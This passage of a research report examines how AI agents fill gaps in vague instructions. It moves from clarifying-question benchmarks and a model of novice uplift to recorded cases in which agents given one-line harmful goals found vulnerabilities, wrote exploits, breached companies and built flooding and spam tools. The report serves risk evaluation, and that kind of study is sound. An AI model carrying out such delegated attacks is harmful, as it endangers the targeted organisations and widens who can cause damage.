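With the option to ask the operator questions, GPT-5.2 went from solving none of the outcome-critical variants to solving 71%, about the same as its 72% on the same tasks with full instructions. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without the option and 48% with it, compared with 96% with full instructions. But Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in only 11% of its attempts, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2, so the operator may still have had information it needed.

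The comparison between GPT-5.2's 69% and Sonnet 4.5's 79% is less informative than it looks. When GPT-5.2 couldn't ask, it failed all 31 outcome-critical variants and solved the other 69. This exact match suggests that Pu and colleagues used GPT-5.2's own runs to sort the variants, in which case the sorting would determine its 69% score. Sonnet 4.5 may have scored higher partly because the variants weren't selected based on its failures.

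On TheAgentCompany's office tasks, agents did poorly when details were missing, even if they could ask about them. Averaged over five models, the success rate was 66% with full instructions, 30% with gaps, and 37% with gaps and the option to ask. These tasks are long and agents often fail them even with full instructions, so learning one missing detail may not be enough. Prompting GPT-5.2 to write a plan before acting made it ask more often, but when it couldn't ask, it succeeded on 31.3% of the tasks, compared with 33.8% without the planning prompt.

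### Finding information versus noticing that it is missing

In SWE-Bench Pro, agents could look in the code for missing information. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues examined more closely what agents looked for. They took 500 problem reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults that human reviewers had judged clear enough to fix, and used GPT-4o to write a much shorter version of each. Agents then worked in three settings: "Full", with the original report; "Hidden", with only the short version; and "Interaction", with the short version and a simulated operator they had to question.

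All six models, which are from 2024 and 2025, solved significantly more problems with questions than without, by up to 74% in relative terms (equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 35%). In the Interaction setting, Qwen 3 Coder solved 46% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6%. Although Sonnet 4 was the stronger model, it did not recover more of the performance it lost to missing information. It reached only 61% of its score in Full, compared with about 80% for Sonnet 3.5, because it did much better when it had the whole report.

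Some questions were about what the software should do, which only the operator could answer. Others were about which files to change, which the agent could have worked out from the code. Weaker models solved a much larger share of problems when they had learned the file locations. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13.2% of the problems where it had asked for them and 4.6% of those where it hadn't. For Sonnet 4, the figures were 46.6% and 43.8%. The models chose when to ask, so the problems where they asked may have been easier or harder than the others. Still, we would expect this pattern if better agents need less help with details they can find for themselves.

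Sonnet 4 also did well in Hidden because it searched the code at length and tried several solutions. This made its runs so expensive that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it on only 100 of the 500 problems. Qwen 3 Coder relied more on prior knowledge, which the researchers say could reflect either programming skill or the presence of the problem and its solution in the training data. The problems are public, and a model that has memorized a fix doesn't need to infer anything from the short report.

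In a separate experiment, agents received either a complete report or a shortened one and could choose whether to ask questions. The right choice was to ask only when the report was shortened, so an agent choosing at random would be right half the time. With a neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time and asked nothing on 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, it was right 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same prompt stressing questions, asked about nearly every report, including 93% of the complete ones. Agents that get useful answers when they ask may therefore still be poor at noticing when they need to ask.

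In *Ask or Assume?* (March 2026), Edwards and Schuster tried to separate those two skills. They also used shortened reports from SWE-Bench Verified, but split the work among several agents so that looking for missing information was separate from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple problems and more on complex ones, and came much closer to the results of agents with complete instructions. Both arrangements used the same model, so at least some of the single agent's failures came from not recognising a gap rather than from an inability to do the work.

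Newer models still have this difficulty. *CONTRA* (October 2026), which proposes another way to choose clarifying questions about code, tested agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It found that the approach from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions, as did simply prompting a model to ask when it needed to. *CONTRA*'s method gathers many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. It had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones on all four agents.

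### Gaps that nobody could guess

In all these tests an agent could sometimes succeed by guessing well. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, also from Scale AI. They put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks, and rejected any gap whose answer an agent could guess or find by searching. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Others contain contradictions, such as a question about northern California that lists schools in the south. A task could enter the benchmark only if reference models that couldn't ask for help failed it at least 95% of the time.

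| Model (April 2026) | Database tasks, all information | Database tasks, can ask | Programming tasks, all information | Programming tasks, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These scores also count the best of three attempts. They are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps. If it had that chance of spotting each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it achieved. Several missing private details can therefore stop a capable agent, even if one alone might do little harm.

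The gaps were also hard to see from the request alone. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it had access to the database, but 11% when Trinh and colleagues gave it only the task description. An agent may have to start the work before it can tell that the data doesn't define "quick".

Because the researchers removed every gap that an agent could fill alone, these figures measure how well agents recognise private details and provide almost no evidence about expert ones. The figures may also be out of date. Scale Labs, the company's research site, now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 on the benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. Those scores may use a different measure from the April pass rates, so they don't show how much the problem has shrunk, but they are a good reason not to assume that the April results describe today's best agents.

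### Research reports that answer a different question

Software tests give a clear pass or fail, but a research report can be accurate and well sourced and still not be what the operator needed. In their October 2026 study of deep research agents, Wen and colleagues measured this on three sets of questions, removing scope, technical terms and preferences from the questions both one at a time and all together. The table shows average scores for ResearchQA, the largest set, graded out of 1 against the original questions' criteria.

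| Agent | Original question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made general | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |

Not every question contained every kind of information, so the columns cover different numbers of questions. Only 27 had preferences to remove. On the other two sets, removing everything lowered scores by 26% to 53%.

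The citations were much less affected. For the two agents whose reports had citations to check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly. The agents were finding real evidence, but for a broader or different question. A smaller share of their search terms came from the operator's question and a larger share had no visible source, which suggests that the models were filling the gaps from what they had learned in training.

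Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses into "ask", "assume" and "unaware". On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 noticed gaps less often when only one kind of information was missing than when all three were. It was unaware in 93% of runs and asked in under 2% when the scope was removed, compared with 80% and just under 10% when the question used general terms. A question without its scope still reads as complete, which may be why the agents so seldom asked about it. DR Tulu hardly ever asked, even when all three kinds of information were missing.

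In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more marks than runs in which it was unaware of the gap. The researchers suggest that agents may be more likely to notice larger gaps, which are also harder to fill correctly, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

Replacing a technical term with a general one can hide a detail that the agent can infer from the rest of the request, or one that it can't. This may explain why general terms do damage despite LHAW's high score for missing context, which includes terminology. In one question about purifying biogas, the researchers changed "sodium hydroxide" to "a base" and "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu's report still discussed both materials, since they are common choices for the job, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. A request for information about "a fungus" gives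 no such clue to the species. The biogas example shows that the purpose of a request can be enough for an agent to recover an expert detail the operator left out, but one example can't establish how often this happens.

### What harmless tasks can show about harmful ones

None of these benchmarks contains a harmful goal, so any conclusion about harmful tasks is an inference. Agents often fill in working knowledge and facts they can look up, but often fail when only the operator knows the answer. This difference seems the most likely finding to carry over to harmful tasks. Missing private details would be a weak obstacle to misuse, because the operator can supply them.

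These benchmarks may understate what an agent could do for someone who has a goal but no detailed instructions, because they count a gap as filled only when the result fits the original instruction. One of Pu and colleagues' tasks asks for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue. If the instruction omits the colour, an agent that picks another blue fails, even though an operator who had never thought about the shade would be satisfied. Someone who cares only about the outcome may accept any workable plan, but the procedure for building LHAW discards variants in which agents reliably complete a different valid task. The best-of-three scores suit an operator who can try again and recognise a success, but they overstate what an agent does reliably on a single attempt.

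In other respects, the results could overstate how well agents fill gaps. The researchers chose tasks that agents could already do, and LHAW removes only one or two pieces from otherwise complete instructions, while a novice's one-sentence goal leaves out nearly everything. Opus 4.5's score fell from 60.5% with one missing piece to 38.7% with two, but this drop can't simply be extrapolated to such a goal, because a goal with fewer requirements also has more acceptable results. In software tasks, the agent can search code and run programs to find and correct wrong assumptions. A task in the physical world may give it no such feedback, and may depend on practical skills that neither the agent nor the novice has.

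Evaluators could apply LHAW's method to dangerous tasks under controlled conditions by testing agents on an expert's full plan and on versions with parts removed. On these tasks, unlike on harmless benchmarks, an agent may refuse. A low score on a one-sentence harmful goal could therefore mean either that the agent could not work out the missing steps or that it recognised the aim and declined.

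## Why would gap-filling help a novice more than an expert?

An expert who gives an agent a one-line goal could have worked out most of the plan without it. A novice could not, so the agent's work is worth more to the novice. This is the basis of an argument that agents will increase the number of people who can carry out complicated and dangerous acts:

1. A complex act needs many correct choices, and one wrong choice can ruin it.
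2. Experts can make these choices and novices can't.
3. An agent that makes the choices for the operator removes most of the difference between them.
4. Novices far outnumber experts, so the number of people able to attempt the act grows.

Exporting cheese is a harmless example. The exporter has to choose the packaging, the transport temperature, a carrier, insurance, a customs code and a label that the other country accepts, and a mistake in any of these could spoil the shipment or leave it stuck at the border. A cheesemaker who has never sold abroad may not know that customs codes exist. If an agent handles all of this, the cheesemaker can export the cheese while knowing almost nothing about how exporting works.

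In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly suggests that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI that makes it easier to kill many people. He also mentions evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so not every attacker is a novice.

### A ten-choice model

Suppose a plan has ten choices and all of them must be right. The expert gets each choice right 95% of the time and the novice 20%. An agent works on the same choices, and a choice turns out right if either the operator or the agent gets it right. If p is the operator's chance of being right and q is the agent's, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is:

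[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]¹⁰

Here (1 − p)(1 − q) is the chance that both get a choice wrong. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Agent's accuracy on each choice | Agent alone | Novice with agent | Expert with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | about 1 in 10 million | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 80% | 11% | 17% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 66% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 92% | 99.5% |

With the 95% agent, the novice does slightly better than an expert working without one. The expert still does better when both use the agent, but the gap shrinks from a factor of millions to about 1.5.

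A weak agent helps the expert more. An agent that is right 50% of the time adds 18 percentage points to the expert's chance of success and only 0.6 to the novice's, because a novice who gets 60% of choices right with its help still almost never gets ten in a row. The novice's gain in percentage points exceeds the expert's only when the agent is right more than about 87% of the time.

The size of each group also matters. Suppose 1,000 experts and 100,000 novices each try once. Without an agent, about 600 experts succeed and probably no novices do. With the 50% agent, about 180 more experts and 600 more novices succeed, though each novice is still very likely to fail. With the 95% agent, about 66,000 novices succeed.

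### Where the model fails

In the model, the agent can help with every choice, but a real agent has to ask for private details such as the transport budget, which novices and experts know equally well. Suppose two of the ten choices are private details, and the agent asks about each 61% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, and otherwise guesses wrongly. With the 95% agent, the novice's chance of success then falls from 66% to 27%, and the expert's from 98% to 36%.

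Physical work and materials still separate the novice from the expert. An agent can't wrap the cheese or supply a refrigerated lorry. If two of the ten choices come up during hands-on work, where the operator has to rely on their own skill, the expert succeeds 88% of the time and the novice 3%. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that an agent can do entirely on a computer and much weaker for tasks that need a laboratory. In one trial, novices with access to AI models did not complete significantly more laboratory tasks than novices without it.

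In the model, the agent's errors are also unrelated to the operator's, but in practice both may fail on the same hard choices. If the 95% agent made the same mistakes as the expert, the agent would not help, and the expert would stay at 60%. The novice would still succeed 60% of the time, down from 66%, even if the novice got wrong every choice that the agent did. Shared errors would therefore weaken the case that gap-filling helps experts but barely affect the case that it helps novices.

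Errors can also cluster in some plans and not others. Suppose the 50% agent is right 95% of the time in half of all fields and 5% of the time in the other half. A novice with a goal from a random field would then succeed 33% of the time instead of 0.6%. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, discusses a calculation of the same form as the ten-choice model, in which fourteen hard laboratory steps, each with a 3% error rate borrowed from surgery, give a 65% chance of overall success. He warns that this estimate is too low because it treats the steps as independent, whereas someone who has succeeded at ten operations is probably a good surgeon and more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh.

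The most doubtful assumption is that a choice is right whenever either party gets it right. This requires someone to recognise the better answer when the two disagree. If the novice leaves everything to the 95% agent, the plan succeeds 60% of the time. If the novice overrules the agent on one of the ten choices, the success rate falls to 13%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a mathematical study of people making judgements with AI assistance, finds that a perfectly rational person using the AI would never do worse than either would alone. But when people combine their own judgement with the AI's badly, a more capable AI can make the result less accurate.

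Novices may also fail to notice that a plan has gone wrong, in which case they have no reason to try again. An operator who recognises the failure can tell the agent to start over, and three independent attempts with a 60% chance of success each give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. Some failures rule out a second attempt even if the operator notices them, for instance when customs officers destroy the cheese.

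### The model alone and the model with a user

Experiments that compare an AI model alone with the same model used by a person show how much the user limits the result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

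When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

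Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the person's opening message left out facts the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so the models had lost much of their advantage before participants chose their answers. Participants then lost more information when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

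In the ten-choice model, a novice with a 95% agent gets each choice right 96% of the time. If the novice instead got 34.5% right, the upper limit from the medical study, a ten-choice plan would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts. This shows how much the argument depends on the operator correctly using what the agent knows, though it isn't a forecast, because a medical question isn't equivalent to one step in a plan.

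The second study found that AI models helped novices a good deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Some participants could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI models. The abstract describes the group with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer.

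| Set of questions | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.107 average, 0.211 best | – |

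(Scores are out of 1. A dash marks a score that the paper's text does not state.)

The models alone did much better than the novices using them on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, and about equally well on the human pathogen test. Novices with models clearly beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but some participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on the first three tests, while the experts had 15 to 30.

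AI models helped these novices but not the medical participants, probably in part because the models were newer and people had hours to question several of them. Another likely reason is that the control groups faced different problems. Anyone can search a health website for the symptoms of a common illness, but novices searching for help with laboratory troubleshooting got almost nothing right, which left more room for a model to help.

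The biology novices also had trouble judging their answers. When they reported complete confidence, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time. Most participants tried to verify the models' output, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. The ten-choice model would predict this when an agent has far more knowledge than its operator. This is only an association, though, and a novice who defers has no protection when the model is wrong.

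Experts have similar difficulties. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it had a median of 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It also summarises a review of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When the person was the stronger partner, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone. When the AI was stronger, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, and a novice with a good agent is in this position.

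*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested doctors on medical consultations. Doctors with an AI assistant also scored lower than the best models alone. They left many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. Including all of them would have raised the doctors' scores above the assistant's, which is the gain expected under the "either is right" rule.

In all these experiments, the AI gave advice and the person produced the final answer. If an agent instead books the carrier and fills in the customs form itself, the cheesemaker doesn't need to understand its recommendations or choose among them. For work done entirely on a computer, the model's score when working alone may therefore be a better guide to what a novice could achieve by delegating than the score of a novice taking advice. This is an inference, since none of the studies tested delegation. The novice still has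 to give the agent the facts it needs, which was one of the two steps that failed in the medical conversations.

### How far each actor is from causing harm

Experts gain from agents too, especially in speed and scale. In the ten-choice model, an expert who completes one plan a month averages 0.6 successes a month. If the 95% agent lets the expert complete ten plans a month, that rises to about 9.8. A novice who also completes ten plans a month with the agent would go from almost no successes to 6.6, so the expert gains more. But the agent makes a larger difference to whether the novice can succeed at all, because the expert could already succeed without it.

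*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is the expertise and resources the actor can use to reach it. Novices, companies and states start with different rungs in place. AI can add rungs such as planning, code and troubleshooting, but the actor still can't reach the gate if the missing rungs are materials, facilities or, for propaganda, an audience that trusts the source.

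*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of biological risks, gives a similar account of who gains what. The table combines the two accounts.

| Actor | What the actor already has | What AI mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | Ordinary tools and public information | Information and troubleshooting, with physical work still a barrier |
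| Person with basic university training | Enough knowledge to ask precise questions and judge answers | Possibly more than a novice gains |
| Expert in the field | The core skills | Speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting |
| Organised group | Pooled skills and infrastructure | Information the group can turn into action |
| Technically capable insider | Access to facilities or systems | More effective use of that access |
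| State | Specialists, data and advanced facilities | A smaller relative gain, but perhaps a larger absolute one |

If Chan and colleagues are right about people with basic training, the biggest gain may go to someone between the novice and the expert. This person lacks many of the expert details but can tell when an answer looks wrong. In the ten-choice model, someone who is right 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of plans alone and 82% with the 95% agent. That gain of 81 percentage points is larger than the novice's or the expert's. As agents do more of the work themselves, the ability to ask good questions may matter less, which would move the largest gain back towards novices.

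### Motive, resources and poor goals

The number of people able to do something harmful may matter less than the number who want to. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated both numbers for a scenario in which a person acting alone causes an epidemic. He estimated that about 89,000 people worldwide could currently do the technical and practical work. That number would rise to about 981,000 if an AI system enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to do the hardest laboratory work, and also helped with planning.

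Righetti assumed that far fewer than one in a million of the people able to cause such an epidemic would try in any given year. On those assumptions, the AI system raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. The risk stays low in absolute terms because so few capable people would try, but it still rises as more people become capable. These numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and the 90% ranges for the yearly risk are wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% with it.

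Money and patience also limit who can act. Righetti counted only people able to spend at least $10,000 on equipment. He assumed that, of those who put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A novice who needs a year to learn the work is therefore likely to give up. An agent that did part of the work could help people who would otherwise stop early, although they would still have to pay for the equipment.

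*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that instructions for attacks have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying them out remained difficult. It adds that agents could begin to remove this difficulty, since they can carry out steps as well as describe them. The historical record is therefore better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

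Novices may also ask for the wrong thing. A cheesemaker might tell an agent to send fresh cheese on a six-week sea voyage, and if the agent follows the instruction exactly, the cheese will arrive spoiled. In the medical study, some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could explain their symptoms, which limited what the chatbot could tell them. An agent good at inferring intent would recognise that the cheesemaker wants to sell cheese abroad, and might suggest air freight or a harder cheese. Asking for the wrong thing therefore becomes less of an obstacle as agents get better at working out what people want. But an operator who wants this kind of correction for a harmful plan has to reveal more of the aim, which gives the agent a better chance of recognising it and declining.

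## What have agents done with harmful goals given in few words?

In several recorded cases, someone gave an agent a harmful goal in a sentence or two, or a security exercise that simulated one, and the agent worked out most of the rest. How much a case shows about gap-filling depends on who chose the target, who wrote the plan and what the agent had to supply. Most of the evidence concerns attacks on computers, where an agent can do the whole job without needing the operator to do any physical work.

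### The same challenges with a chatbot and with an agent

Two studies by RAND, an American research organisation, come closest to comparing advice with delegation, because they used the same challenges.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Half could use chatbots from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The researchers chose the targets and the participants had to work out what to do, although a series of questions led them through each attack. Access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. It raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but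 almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without a chatbot. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot helped people get started more than it helped them carry out the later steps.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and a researcher stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the people in the trial had eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20 to solve.

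The researchers still chose the targets in this second study, but the agent wrote the plan and carried it out. The result matches what the ten-choice model predicts when an accurate agent acts directly instead of advising a novice. However, the AI models were also newer than in the first study, and nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Researchers also typed the prompts. A novice could have typed the same words, but might not have noticed a hung process or known when the attack had succeeded. In one instance, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system. The practice systems also had no defenders who might have noticed and blocked the attack.

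*Script Kiddie Uplift* is at the other end of the range of specification levels. A script kiddie is a low-skill attacker who takes whatever opportunities come up. Che, Poveda and colleagues divided eight attack tasks into smaller steps, which experts checked for feasibility. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. The attempts with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

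Che and colleagues also combined the results task by task and estimated that a participant with the code had a 59% chance of getting further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant, which they attribute to having only eight tasks. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, the weaker performers closed 47% of their gap to the top performers on average. That fits the argument that novices gain more, but the study did not test gap-filling. Experts had already broken the plan into steps before any novice or model saw the task, so the study measured help with carrying out those steps.

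In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to complete a series of laboratory tasks by hand. Of those who could consult mid-2025 models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is four people and five. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from those models, but it rules out a dramatic one. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains on biology tasks done on a computer. Hong and colleagues' result does not show what a novice could achieve by delegating, because participants had to carry out every step themselves and had nothing to which they could delegate laboratory bench work.

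### A one-paragraph request to find a flaw

Anthropic gave very short instructions when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially released only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that their prompt was a paragraph that "essentially amounts to" a request to find a security vulnerability in a program. The model then read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and repeated this as needed. It ended by reporting either no flaw or a flaw with code demonstrating it. Carlini and colleagues report that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

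After the researchers chose which software to examine, the model scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, used the scores to choose where to look, and carried out the whole investigation from there. In this report's terms, it filled in nearly all the expert details.

But the set-up supplied a good deal of expertise that the prompt did not. Security specialists had built an isolated computer with the program and its source code ready to run. They focused on a class of flaws that existing tools can confirm with near certainty, which avoided most false alarms. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy judge whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. Professional reviewers then checked the most serious reports before anyone contacted the software's maintainers. A novice with the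 same prompt but without this set-up would probably get worse results, although the set-up did not include a description of the flaw or instructions for using it.

Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. The engineers left it running overnight and found a complete, working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in the morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried this, how many times, or how often the model failed, so its success rate is unknown.

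These engineers are novices only in a narrow sense, since they write software for a living, can set up a program for testing, and knew which kind of flaw to ask for. They are in a much stronger position than the cheesemaker who has never heard of customs codes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model seeming capable, and outsiders could check few of its claims at first because over 99% of the flaws were unfixed and Anthropic was withholding the details. It published coded fingerprints of some findings so it could later prove it had them.

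Elsewhere, the same report gives totals for one search of an operating system, which took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, so if each came from a separate run, only a few runs in every hundred found anything. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A one-line request made once will usually produce nothing, but it may be enough for someone who can afford to repeat it a thousand times and sort the results.

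The success rate also rose quickly. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. It started from flaws that another model had already found, so the experiment measures only one part of an attack, though that part used to require a specialist.

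### Attackers' own prompts

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded everything and passed it to security researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with the agents. According to the researchers, the attacker often gave vague prompts and "allowed Claude to fill in the gaps". The agent searched for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had got in and collected the data. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies, though nothing in them confirms that he made any money.

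*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security researchers at Talos, examines similar logs from a range of attackers. Anthropic sees such conversations through the accounts it bans, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows who supplied what in four of the cases.

| Operator | What the operator supplied | What the agent supplied | Evidence about the operator's skill | Described by |
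|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who breached at least 14 companies | Apparently the targets, and orders such as "recon this" | The search for weaknesses, attack code, data collection, estimates of what the data was worth | Vague prompts and careless mistakes | Help Net Security |
| Builder of a tool that floods a system with traffic | The aim, nearly 2,000 devices seemingly under their control already, simple requests for changes | All the software | Questions about how their own tool worked | Talos |
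| Sender of bulk email to people who had not signed up for it | Address lists, several design ideas, orders as short as "u do it" | Choice of methods, software, server settings, repairs | Understood email well and programming poorly | Talos |
| Affiliates of a data-theft group | The targets and general goals, such as retrieving data | Exploration of each network, scripts, summaries | Membership of an experienced group, though often no direct understanding of each target's systems | Anthropic |

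In all four cases, people left most of the plan to the agent. The logs are good evidence of this because they record the requests and what the agents did, but they are weaker evidence of uplift because nobody observed the same people trying without an agent.

A short prompt does not prove ignorance, since Anthropic's own security researchers used one too. In the case of the 14 companies, the researchers also point to the attacker's blunders. He asked the agent to edit a CV with his full name on it, and he confirmed his home internet address to it. These mistakes show that he was careless, but a careless person may still know how to break into a computer. He also seems to have repeatedly stolen other people's agent installations, which takes at least some skill. The person building the traffic-flooding tool is more clearly a novice, because they had to ask how their own software worked and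 so could hardly have written it.

The email case provides the best evidence of where an agent's gap-filling falls short. Receiving mail services use a digital signature to check that a message really comes from its stated sender. Signing email correctly takes expert knowledge, and the agent never got it working in the period the logs cover. Google's mail service eventually began limiting the messages. Talos found that the agent spent a substantial share of its time repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. The operator, who knew email, noticed when the figures looked wrong, as with a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, which a novice might well have believed.

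From cases like these, Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced tools that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve them. Experts built highly effective ones. Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says the line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how they combine and direct the agent's work. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled of these attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

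The two findings can be reconciled. A count of techniques measures how many someone tried, and an agent can suggest the same list to anybody. Talos was judging something closer to how many of them worked. An agent may well have helped beginners try nearly as wide a range of techniques as an expert would, without getting an expert's results.

Anthropic's September 2026 report states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases support a narrower claim, because few of the attackers look like novices, though they did work that used to take a team, which is a large uplift. The cases include a Russian espionage operation; a group with two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company; and a lone activist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets and used a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic also says that it picked the most notable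 and novel cases rather than typical ones.

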